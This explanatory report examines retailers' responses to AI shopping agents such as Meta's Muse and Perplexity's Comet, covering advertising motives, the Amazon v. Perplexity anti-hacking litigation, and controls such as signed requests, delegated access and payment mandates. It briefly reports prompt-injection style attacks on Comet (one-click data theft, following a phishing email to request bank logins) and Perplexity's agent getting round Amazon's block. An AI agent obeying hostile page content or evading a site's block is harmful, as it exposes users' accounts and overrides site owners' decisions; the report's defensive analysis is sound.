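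Amazon's complaint about identification is harder to classify, because knowing which agent is visiting would help Amazon both protect its customers and exclude competitors. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics fear disclosure rules could shield Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, from competition. The security case for disclosure would be much stronger if Amazon said what a declared agent had to do to be allowed in.

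## What do retailers stand to gain commercially from keeping agents out?

Keeping agents out keeps shoppers on a retailer's own pages, where the retailer can show them ads, suggest extra purchases and learn what they want. Amazon's most obvious stake is its advertising revenue, which was $78.0 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon would therefore have a strong reason to block Muse even if Muse were perfectly safe.

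### Ads that an agent can ignore

When someone searches Amazon for walking boots, some of the results are sponsored listings, for which brands and sellers typically pay Amazon per click. A person may click on a sponsored pair because it is at the top. An agent looking for waterproof boots in size 42 can read the whole page and compare every pair, so a place at the top should count for less. Amazon earns nothing from an ad the agent ignores. If the agent clicks, the advertiser pays for a visit by software, and will probably bid less for ads if those clicks rarely lead to sales. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, calls Muse a threat to Amazon because it bypasses the ads that human visitors see.

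Amazon sold $19.64 billion of advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, according to company results analysed in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026). Ads made up only 9.7% of Amazon's net sales but probably a much larger share of its profit. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $8.7 billion in North America and $1.6 billion abroad for the two segments that include its stores and their ads. If Amazon kept more than about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, the rest of those segments lost money overall. Amazon doesn't publish the profit margin on its ads, but a sponsored listing costs very little to show.

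The $19.64 billion overstates what shopping agents threaten, because it includes ads on other websites and on Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Amazon doesn't give separate figures for these.

Agents had not visibly reduced Amazon's advertising revenue by October. Growth in that revenue, excluding currency effects, fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, but Amazon attributed this mainly to moving its Prime Day sale into June. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents were not the cause, which is believable because Muse could use Amazon for only 12 days of the quarter. If agents placed one in 6,150 of Amazon's orders and ignored every ad, Amazon would lose about $13 million of advertising revenue a year. The loss would be roughly $310 million at 0.4% of orders and $7.8 billion at 10%, so Amazon has good reason to act before agents become popular.

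### What else a retailer could lose

A person who comes for boots may also buy socks. Goswami expects retailers like Amazon to protect their chance to pitch such add-on purchases, because an agent with narrow instructions would ignore the pitch. It is hard to estimate how much revenue retailers would lose this way. Muse's average order of about $200 doesn't settle the question, since people may use agents for more expensive products.

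The retailer also learns less about its customers when an agent shops for them. On its own site, it can see which boots someone compared and which pair they nearly bought. If Muse compares boots across several shops, Meta can see the whole comparison, but each shop sees only the pages Muse opened there. Customer Experience Dive reports that experts warn AI companies could charge merchants for this information, which shops used to collect themselves.

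Agents could weaken loyalty too. Someone who pays for Amazon's Prime membership may check Amazon first out of habit, but an agent can easily check five shops every time. Amazon's own general AI assistant, Alexa+, may have the opposite effect. According to Retail Dive, shoppers who try it join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. This doesn't prove that the assistant persuades them to join, because people who already like Amazon are more likely to try it.

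Control over recommendations could matter most in the long run. If people ask Muse which boots to buy, Meta influences which brands and shops they consider, and could charge for prominent placement, as Amazon does now. Walmart keeps some of this control without a general ban. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

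### Amazon's own agents

Amazon replaced its Rufus assistant with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. More than 400 million customers used the assistant in the year to October, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). It compares products, shows a year of price history and manages recurring deliveries. Its Auto-Buy feature can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the customer has set. The customer may not see the order before it goes through.

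Jassy said in October that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. Some of that difference probably reflects what they are buying, since a person choosing a television has more use for an assistant than someone reordering toothpaste. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Grows Sales 10% in North America in Q4 2025* reports Amazon's statement that Rufus helped deliver nearly $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales" in 2025. "Annualized" means a yearly rate, so the extra sales during 2025 may have been lower. If the estimate is roughly right, a retailer can benefit a lot from running its own agent.

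CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* describes Buy for Me as a feature for buying select products from other brands' sites when Amazon doesn't sell them. By early 2026, Rufus could use it to shop tens of millions of items, according to a company statement quoted by EcommerceBytes.

When Amazon buys from another store for a customer, that store gains an order but loses much of what Amazon protects by blocking Muse. The customer never browses the store's pages, so the store can't easily suggest other products, and Amazon learns what the customer was looking for. The store may also need Amazon's records if the customer later denies placing the order. A store that agreed to this arrangement has made a business decision, but if Amazon buys from a store that hasn't agreed, it is doing what it criticises Meta for.

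### Jassy's "value exchange"

Amazon has said for more than a year that it expects to work with outside agents. On an earnings call in October 2025, Jassy said the customer experience had to improve and that Amazon needed "the right exchange of value". Modern Retail (2025) took his remarks as the first clear sign that Amazon was open to outside shopping agents. Amazon still sued Perplexity the next month, and in February 2026 Jassy again asked for a "value exchange that makes sense for both parties".

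By October 2026 Amazon had blocked Muse, but Jassy still expected to work with "horizontal agents", meaning general assistants that shop across many stores. He expected Alexa for Shopping to remain the main agent people used on Amazon, Digital Commerce 360 reports. He also said few people shopped through outside agents because the experience was "still not great".

On the earlier calls, Jassy complained that agents got prices wrong and lacked customers' shopping history. These are faults in the service, not security risks, and Amazon could help fix them. It could supply correct prices and delivery dates through a connection and share a customer's order history with their permission.

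"Value exchange" does not specify who would pay whom. Amazon might want a commission, data about what customers ask for, or a promise that Muse will show sponsored listings. Meta might want a commission for bringing in the sale. Yelp's position is clearer because it admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme. But reviews and business listings are much of what Yelp offers, while a retailer can also profit when an agent buys something. eBay's talks with potential partners suggest that it too sees access as negotiable.

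Walmart had partnered with Meta before Black Friday. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would "work with folks on the terms that makes sense for them", which suggests the terms vary between retailers.

### What a block costs

Retailers lose little by blocking agents while few customers arrive through AI services. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites Emarketer research that found that AI-referred traffic to US retail sites rose 393% in the first quarter of 2026. But a Bain analysis published in November put AI assistants' share of retailers' traffic below 1%.

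Those visitors may be worth more than average. Kohl's chief executive, Michael Bender, said agentic commerce was still small but drew shoppers who spent more than others. It is less clear how often AI-referred visitors buy something. Jassy said customers who used Rufus were about 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but that figure is a poor guide to visitors whom ChatGPT sends to a shop. Rufus users were already on Amazon, and people who ask detailed questions about a product are often close to buying it.

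Amazon can also benefit from shoppers using AI for research without letting agents in. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. Customers who ask a chatbot about boots and then visit Amazon's site themselves still see its ads.

Amazon sold more than 30 billion items in 2025, so its $78.0 billion of advertising revenue is at most about $2.60 per item. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it also makes $5 on selling an item. An order from an agent that ignores ads then earns Amazon $5, while one from a person earns up to $7.60. On these rough numbers, blocking the agent is more profitable if at least two-thirds of the blocked customers come back and buy the item themselves. The required share rises if the sale itself is more profitable, but many Prime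 members probably would come back.

The sales at risk were also tiny by Amazon's standards. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million shoppers had made one $200 purchase that would otherwise have gone to Amazon, Amazon would have lost $500 million in sales, which is what its online stores take in about every 16 hours.

Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace also lose orders when Amazon blocks agents, even if they would have welcomed them. Amazon could lose more sales itself if customers get used to starting with Muse and buying wherever it works. Amazon ranks first among North American online retailers by sales, but only 158th in the AI commerce rankings that Digital Commerce 360 publishes with ReFiBuy.

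Other retailers have more to gain from agents. Macy's chief executive, Tony Spring, described them as a chance to take part in "a larger pie". A shop that few people visit by habit loses little when an agent skips its home page, and may win a customer who would otherwise have gone to Amazon. Walmart may have reasoned the same way, which would help explain why it and Amazon chose opposite policies.

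### Four tests of motive

Companies rarely admit to blocking a rival for commercial gain, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they do. A retailer concerned mainly with security would probably follow its own rules when its agents visit other sites, and treat equally risky agents alike. It would also try to offer agents a safe way to use its site and give some evidence of harm.

| Test | Amazon | eBay | Walmart |
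|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold its own agent to the same rule? | Not fully: its Amzn-User bot identifies itself but may not follow every robots.txt instruction | Unclear | Unclear |
| Does it admit partners that pose the same risk? | No, it bars all outside agents | Unclear; it was in talks with potential partners | It admits approved agents, including Muse |
| Did it offer a safe route before blocking? | None known for Muse; it asked Meta to remove the site | Partly: it allows some agent-assisted navigation | It announced a route in October, with no known block on Muse |
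| Did it publish evidence of harm? | No technical evidence in its reported statements about Muse | None known for Muse | Not applicable; it did not block Muse |

Amazon already holds its customers' passwords and addresses, so Alexa for Shopping doesn't bring another company into their accounts when it uses Amazon's store. It would be unfair to fail Amazon on the first test for that alone. A better comparison is what Amazon's software does on other companies' sites. Amzn-User falls short there, although it only fetches information. The result for Buy for Me depends on whether Amazon identifies its software and gets each store's agreement.

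Amazon partly passes the second test, because it is not admitting a favoured partner with the same weaknesses as Muse. But its ban also shuts out safe agents.

Amazon does business with Meta in other areas. In its October results, it listed Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had signed new agreements with its cloud business. It also announced a preview of Strands Box, a tool that lets developers set rules for what an agent may do and access. Amazon evidently believes such rules can make agents safer, but it could reasonably argue that a shop can't see which rules Meta has applied to Muse.

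Meta is partly responsible for the lack of a safe route, since it gave Amazon no notice, and building a connection in the 12 days between the launch and the block would have been difficult. But Jassy had been talking publicly about partnerships for almost 11 months, and Amazon could have started with a temporary arrangement that let Muse browse without signing in.

Amazon may also have good reason to keep some evidence private, because a detailed description of how Muse handles passwords could help thieves. It could still say how many accounts, if any, had unauthorised orders without revealing how those orders were made.

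For eBay, too many answers are missing to infer a motive. Walmart does well, but it expects to gain sales from agents, so its open policy also serves its commercial interest. Its result therefore doesn't mean that it cares more about customers' security than Amazon does.

### What Amazon could say in its defence

A security risk can be real even when the retailer warning about it has a commercial motive. Amazon profits from keeping people on its site, but a thief could still use an Amazon password stolen from Meta. Amazon also has a commercial interest in preventing fraud, because fraud leads to chargebacks and may drive customers away. Meta, in turn, has a financial incentive to describe Muse as safe.

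Amazon can also argue that a negotiated deal is a security measure. A contract could require Muse to identify itself on every visit and Meta to hand over the record of the customer's approval when someone disputes an order. It could also settle who pays for the wrong monitor and who handles the customer's complaint. Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps is more convincing here, because a restaurant and an app can agree in advance who refunds a cold meal. Even a fee could be legitimate if it covered the extra cost of fraud checks and customer support.

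The same contract could include terms unrelated to safety, such as a commission on every sale or a minimum number of sponsored listings. Amazon would have a good security reason to refuse an agent company that won't identify its agent or accept liability for its mistakes. If the company agreed to do both and Amazon still refused because the agent wouldn't show sponsored listings, Amazon would be protecting its advertising revenue.

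## What have US courts made of Amazon's security claims?

US courts have not decided whether Amazon's security claims are sound. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found Amazon's evidence of a security risk weak, but it decided the case mainly on whether an AI agent's maker or the customer using the agent enters Amazon's computers. The case is about Perplexity's Comet, and the reasoning may not protect Meta's Muse, which works differently.

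### Amazon's complaint

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the opening of the complaint, in which Amazon likens Perplexity to "any other intruder". Amazon asked that Perplexity be open about its agent and accept Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customers' accounts.

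The dispute began in 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it ran itself, which made returns difficult, according to Kaba. Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet, released in July 2025, used the customer's own account instead. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges a Perplexity executive falsely denied that Comet was "agentic". Amazon then blocked Comet on 19 August, but Perplexity got round the block within a day.

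The accusation that Comet posed as Chrome rests on the browser name it declared. Amazon says other browsers with AI agents use a distinct name when the agent is working. But Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, notes that Vivaldi and Brave also use Chrome's name much of the time, so the name alone is weak evidence of deceit. Comet's quick update after Amazon's block is stronger evidence, although the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), says the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

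Amazon relied on published demonstrations of attacks to argue that Comet put customers at risk. In one, called CometJacking, a single click let an attacker steal data through the assistant. In another, Comet opened the link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank login details. Comet had security weaknesses in 2025, but in the reported allegations Amazon doesn't identify any customer who lost money or data because of them. Educated Guesswork doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, since every browser has flaws and ordinary card fraud is common.

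Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000. Its advertising business was taking in $260,000 about every two minutes, but the federal law requires a loss of only $5,000. Amazon's engineers had analysed network traffic to tell Comet from ordinary customers. The company also complained about the cost of filtering agents out of its advertising figures, because advertisers pay only for ads that people see. The costs it reported were for detecting, blocking and filtering out Comet, not for repairing damage from an attack.

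### Perplexity's answer

Perplexity relied on the customer's permission and said that Comet stores passwords only on the customer's device. In its appeal, it said the agent behaved no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

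Amazon's complaint lends some support to that accusation because it includes advertising costs. In a public statement about Comet, Amazon also singled out the "significantly degraded" shopping experience, rather than security, as a reason for asking Perplexity to stay out of its store. This suggests that security was not Amazon's only important reason for suing.

### Can a customer let in an agent that Amazon has banned?

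Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 federal anti-hacking law that is mainly criminal but also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. It also sued under a similar California law with a broader definition of access.

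Comet's users had given it permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. The court therefore had to consider whose permission counts and who was accessing Amazon's computers. Three earlier cases help with these questions, though none involved an AI agent.

Amazon's best precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page and, with their permission, sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook blocked Power and told it to stop, but Power continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a site can withdraw a company's permission even if users willingly shared their passwords, and a company that continues after a formal warning breaks the CFAA. Amazon had also sent a warning and put up a block. Perplexity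 could answer that Power entered Facebook's computers itself, whereas Comet runs on the customer's own machine.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. This helps Perplexity argue that breaking a site's rules isn't the same as hacking it. Perplexity also relied on the court's description of access as entering a computer system. Amazon could respond that the officer was allowed into the database, while Perplexity's agent was never allowed into Amazon's accounts.

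In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the company hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The appeals court doubted that reading pages open to everyone could count as access without authorisation, and it upheld a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The developer of an agent that only reads public product pages could cite this ruling in its defence. The ruling is a weaker defence for placing orders, because Comet signed in to password-protected Amazon accounts.

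### The trial court sided with Amazon

Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close at a hearing in March 2026 but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that Chesney followed *Power Ventures*. Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", and under that precedent that permission was not enough.

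The order would have kept Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order later proved wrong. The order apparently never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the appeals court then suspended it.

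Even this ruling did not endorse Amazon's account of the security risks. Chesney found that Amazon would suffer lasting harm mainly because Perplexity intended to keep entering the accounts, and did not need to decide how likely criminals were to hijack Comet. The hours the engineers spent blocking Comet were enough to meet the $5,000 requirement.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling Chesney's reasoning "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents.

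### The appeals court did not

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. They concluded that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

This conclusion depends on where Comet runs. The customer's computer contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from it and send back instructions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others explained in a brief supporting Perplexity that those servers never contact Amazon's directly.

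The judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and that here the customer accesses Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission.

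Amazon's lawyer had argued that Comet stops shopping as soon as someone cuts its connection to Perplexity, so the customer can't be the only one accessing the site. Educated Guesswork accepts that the agent would stop, but notes that Perplexity could avoid the problem by putting a smaller AI model on the customer's computer. Amazon would presumably object to that version too. However, a company could also send its own commands through a customer's browser without the customer asking for anything. The judges allowed for this, saying that the answer might differ if Perplexity controlled the assistant so as to enter Amazon's servers.

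The judges were also wary of making ordinary shoppers criminally liable. If Perplexity was breaking the CFAA, a customer who asked Comet to buy boots could in theory be guilty of helping it. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, which in this case helped Perplexity.

### What the judges said about security

To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show it would likely suffer harm that money could not easily repair. It cited the security risks and the possibility that Comet would choose a poor price or delivery option.

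The judges called the cyber-risk argument weak. Amazon said several security researchers had confirmed the dangers, but Perplexity replied that it had since dealt with any such risks and that Amazon's own expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. Smith, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the declaration gave "some support" to the idea that Comet could introduce security risks.

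Amazon's argument about bad purchases also failed. In an earlier case, a company showed that its reputation was threatened because customs officers had detained goods it had promised to customers. A slightly worse shopping experience is harder to measure, and customers who chose to use Comet might blame Comet instead of Amazon.

These findings count against Amazon, because it had a strong incentive to present its best evidence when it asked for an immediate ban. But they don't show that Comet is safe, because the judges were assessing an early, incomplete record and asking whether Amazon itself would suffer lasting harm. A flaw could put some customers at serious risk without causing Amazon that kind of harm.

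### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August. It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon wanted the full court to hear the case and called Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Amazon blocked Muse ten days later.

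Amazon then returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on Perplexity's servers not accessing Amazon's. It remains an accusation, and it is the latest widely known step in the case. No final judgment was known by early December.

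Amazon and Meta are not known to be suing each other over Muse.

### Would the same reasoning protect Muse?

Muse would probably be harder to defend than Comet because its browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact Amazon directly. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reads the August ruling as covering agents that reach a site through the user's browser rather than the developer's servers. Muse looks more like Power on this point, and Amazon has told Meta to stay out, as Facebook told Power. Amazon could therefore use a precedent that Meta won when it was called Facebook.

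Meta could still argue that Muse is a tool and that the customer is the one using Amazon's site, wherever the browser runs. The judges limited their decision to Comet, so it is hard to predict how they would respond. The question would become urgent if Meta tried to get around Amazon's block, which it is not known to have done.

### May a shop block an agent, and may the agent get round it?

The judges only refused to order Perplexity to stay out of Amazon. They did not order Amazon to admit Comet, although press reports that the ruling "allows" Comet to shop there could give that impression. Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet, and Smith noted that it can still regulate access through its terms of service. No court is known to have ordered Amazon to admit a shopping agent. In *hiQ*, a court did order a site to stop blocking a visitor, but that case involved public profiles and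 a company whose business depended on them.

Amazon's terms already limited agents to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (March 2026). The pop-up that Muse users saw in September also relied on the customer's agreement with Amazon, not on hacking law. But enforcing such an agreement in court would mean suing customers, which few shops would want to do. Educated Guesswork objects to holding the software's maker responsible instead, because a website could then use its terms against any browser with a built-in ad blocker.

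The courts have only partly settled whether an agent company may evade a block. In the August ruling, the judges found that Perplexity probably did not break the two computer-access laws, based on the facts they had. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal would outweigh the customer's permission if Perplexity had accessed the site itself, or whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong for which a court can award damages).

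Amazon's complaint includes a separate CFAA claim that Perplexity intended to defraud it by hiding the agent's activity. The agent's alleged disguise as Chrome matters most to this claim, but Chesney's order did not address the claim and Amazon did not argue it on appeal. The courts have therefore not ruled on whether the alleged disguise was fraudulent.

The courts could also decide the rest of the case on access and permission, without ruling on whether Comet is dangerous. If the security question reaches trial, Amazon will need better evidence than it offered in 2026, such as an attack that its expert can reproduce against a current version of Comet on Amazon's own site.

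## Can retailers control these risks without shutting agents out?

Retailers don't need a ban to control most of the risks they named. They can check which company runs an agent, let customers grant access without sharing a password, and cap what the agent spends. These controls help much less when a web page tricks an authorised agent, or when the agent picks the wrong product. Several of the controls were also new or little used by Black Friday 2026, so the case for a temporary ban is stronger than for a permanent one.

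### Signed requests

Any bot can call itself Muse. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, makes such a claim checkable by adding a cryptographic signature. The agent company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process roughly like this:

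1. The agent company publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its request to the shop. The signature covers the shop's domain and has an expiry time, and the request normally also gives the address of the public key.
3. The shop fetches the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its own rules for that agent, such as a limit on pages per minute.

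A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the company's key. Meunier and Major say it doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. A company whose address has a bad reputation could also switch to a new one. If a thief steals the private key, the company can remove the public key from its list, but each shop will keep accepting the thief's requests until it refreshes its saved copy.

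Visa and Mastercard add a registration step. In October 2025 Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard released a framework that helps shops recognise agents using its Agent Pay system. Under both, the card network lists the public keys of the agents it has approved. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that each request also carries a label marking it as browsing or paying. Their company, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can look up the key for a shop, reject expired or repeated requests, and check the label and the signature. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) ties each signature to one site and one action, so an attacker who copies a request to browse can't use it to pay.

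Signing would address Amazon's complaint that Muse didn't identify itself, but it wouldn't satisfy Perplexity, which objects to identification partly on privacy grounds. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to limit wanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. But a shop using it might not know which company to contact when an agent misbehaves.

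### Permission instead of a password

With delegated access, the customer signs in on the retailer's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The retailer then gives the agent a limited token and checks it each time the agent makes a request.

Walmart announced a system along these lines on 21 October. Customers register each AI assistant as a separate "Agent Profile" in their Walmart account, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and they can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

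On Forter's network, 26% of agent orders were under $50 and another 46% were between $50 and $200. If Walmart's orders were similar, a $50 limit would let an agent place about a quarter of them without asking, and a $200 limit nearly three-quarters. A cap on the monthly total would be safer than a cap on each order, because with only a per-order cap, a tricked agent could place one $199 order after another.

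Approved agents connect through the Walmart Agent Gateway instead of clicking through the website, which Walmart considers slow and error-prone for them, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The Gateway uses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools. Walmart says customers can buy their usual brands without directly giving the agent their personal information or purchase history, according to Сизов's *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (2026).

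A connection like this also limits what a tricked agent can do, because the agent can use only the functions the retailer provides. If Walmart leaves out a function for changing the delivery address, a hostile web page can't make the agent change it through the Gateway.

Shopify first opened its catalogue, which agents can search without logging in. The buyer is needed only later, to confirm the order and pass any identity check. Searching doesn't expose customer accounts, so Shopify could open the catalogue widely at little risk to shoppers. Sharing one catalogue also means that thousands of small shops don't each have to build their own connection to agents.

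### Payment tokens and checkout protocols

A payment token stands in for the card number and can carry its own limits. Fourez (2025) explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that registered agents can enter Mastercard's tokens in the ordinary card fields of a shop's checkout, so the shop doesn't need a new payment page. Shops that want a deeper connection can also receive the contents of the cart, the spending limit and how long the permission is valid.

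An agent checkout protocol replaces the checkout page with structured messages. Typically, the agent asks to buy certain items, and the shop replies with the total and delivery options. The agent sends a payment token, and the shop accepts or refuses the order. Because the total comes straight from the shop, the agent is less likely to quote an old price, a problem Jassy had complained about. Google launched its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 so that agents could buy from different retailers without a custom integration for each, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*.

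Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records of what the customer authorised. An "open" record sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a "closed" one authorises a single finished order. The shop receives a checkout record, called the *Checkout Mandate*, and the companies that process the payment receive a separate payment record. Customers can also use the Checkout Mandate to restrict the agent to certain shops and items.

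### One $200 order, checked at each step

Take again the customer who wants a $200 monitor that can charge a laptop, and suppose that the agent and the shop both support Mastercard's system. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that fits with AP2, describes most of the steps:

1. The customer's card provider issues a credential that links the card to the customer's phone. It lasts about a year.
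2. The customer tells the agent to spend up to $200 at one named shop. The phone signs these limits, which stay valid for between one and 30 days. FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, describes a biometric check at this stage, such as a fingerprint.
3. The agent sends the shop a signed request. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature against Mastercard's list of approved agents.
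4. The agent fills the cart, and the shop signs a record of the contents and the total.
5. The agent signs one record for the shop and another for the payment network. Both expire after about five minutes, and a shared code ties the payment to that cart.
6. The agent pays with a token. The payment network checks the amount and the shop against the customer's limits.

| Party | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
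|---|---|---|
| Shop | Mastercard has approved the agent, and the customer authorised it to buy within the limits | Whether the monitor suits the customer |
| Payment network | The amount and the shop are within the limits | What is in the cart, unless someone discloses it |
| Card provider | The customer's phone signed the limits for this card | Whether the agent understood the request |
| Customer | The final order matches the signed limits | Why the agent chose this monitor |

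The payment should fail if the total is $201. But every check could still pass if the agent picked a $200 monitor that can't charge a laptop, because Mastercard enforces limits on the amount and the seller but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. The customer could prevent this by choosing the monitor and allowing the agent to buy only that item, but then the agent has much less to do.

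Human confirmation is the other safeguard. In Mastercard's immediate mode, the customer reviews the final cart and the phone signs it, which gives the agent about 15 minutes to complete the order. The signature gives the shop evidence of approval that a click on its website can't provide. When the customer has let the agent buy alone, the shop can decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). But customers may still approve the wrong product, for example if they don't know that some monitors can't charge a laptop.

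The signed records should help show whether a customer authorised an order. Mastercard's specification doesn't cover disputes, though, so the records don't determine who pays when an order goes wrong.

### Controls that need no new standard

A retailer can let agents browse but require customers to check out themselves. The agent finds a product and sends a link, and the customer signs in and pays. The agent company then doesn't need the customer's password for the shop, and the agent can't place an order the customer hasn't approved. Coach already keeps agents off its own checkout, and eBay's ban on orders without human review has a similar aim. The customer loses some convenience, and the retailer still has to deal with scraping.

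Limits on request rates protect a shop's servers, but they are a little imprecise under Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major don't allow a signing key to belong to an individual person, because it could be used to track them. If a shop receives 50,000 signed page requests from Muse in an hour, the signatures alone don't show whether 1,000 customers' agents read 50 pages each or one customer's agent read them all. Once customers have signed in, the shop can set a limit for each account instead.

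An account limit would also have shortened the cart holds at The RealReal. If each account could hold the same item only twice a day, for 20 minutes each time, Muse could have kept an item from other shoppers for 40 minutes instead of much of the day. Someone with several accounts could still get round the limit, with or without an agent.

### How far adoption had gone by Black Friday

On Forter's network, the share of agent orders that went through a checkout protocol fell from 85% in the week of Muse's launch to 20% in the week of 23 November.

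The protocols' share of agent orders fell because the fastest-growing agents ordered through store pages, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that shops were abandoning protocols. ChatGPT and Google's agent used protocols, while Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT's separate agent mode used store pages. Total agent orders rose 16-fold between the first week of September and the end of November. If the protocols' 85% share also held in that first week, protocol orders grew nearly fourfold and orders on store pages grew about 85-fold.

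A retailer that accepted agent orders only through protocols would therefore have turned away about four in five of them. Those orders could still have had safeguards, since Muse could use a single-use card on an ordinary checkout page, and an agent can sign its requests there too. Forter's figure is a share of orders, so it doesn't show how many shops supported a protocol.

The Black Friday weekend did little to test the controls because agents placed few orders. By early December, no major theft through Walmart's Gateway or the checkout protocols was known, but their fraud and dispute rates weren't known either, and many chargebacks arrive weeks after a purchase. Walmart had promised Agent Profiles within a month of its October announcement, so customers had at most about a week to set them up before the weekend. International Business Times judged on 3 December that neither Amazon's approach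 nor Walmart's had yet shown that shoppers were ready to let an agent pay.

### Which risks the controls cover

The ratings below are judgements about how the controls would work if both the shop and the agent company used them properly.

| Risk | Main control | Covered? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals shop passwords from an agent company | Delegated access | Mostly | Passwords that the company already holds |
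| A criminal's bot poses as a known agent | Signed requests | Mostly | A stolen signing key, for a while |
| A thief uses the real agent with a stolen card or account | Confirmation on the customer's own phone | Partly | A thief who also controls the phone |
| The agent overspends or buys from the wrong seller | Limited payment token | Mostly | Repeated orders, if the limit applies to each one |
| The customer falsely denies approving an order | Signed record of approval | Partly | Untested rules on who pays |
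| Agents overload the site | Limits on request rates | Partly | Agents that hide their identity |
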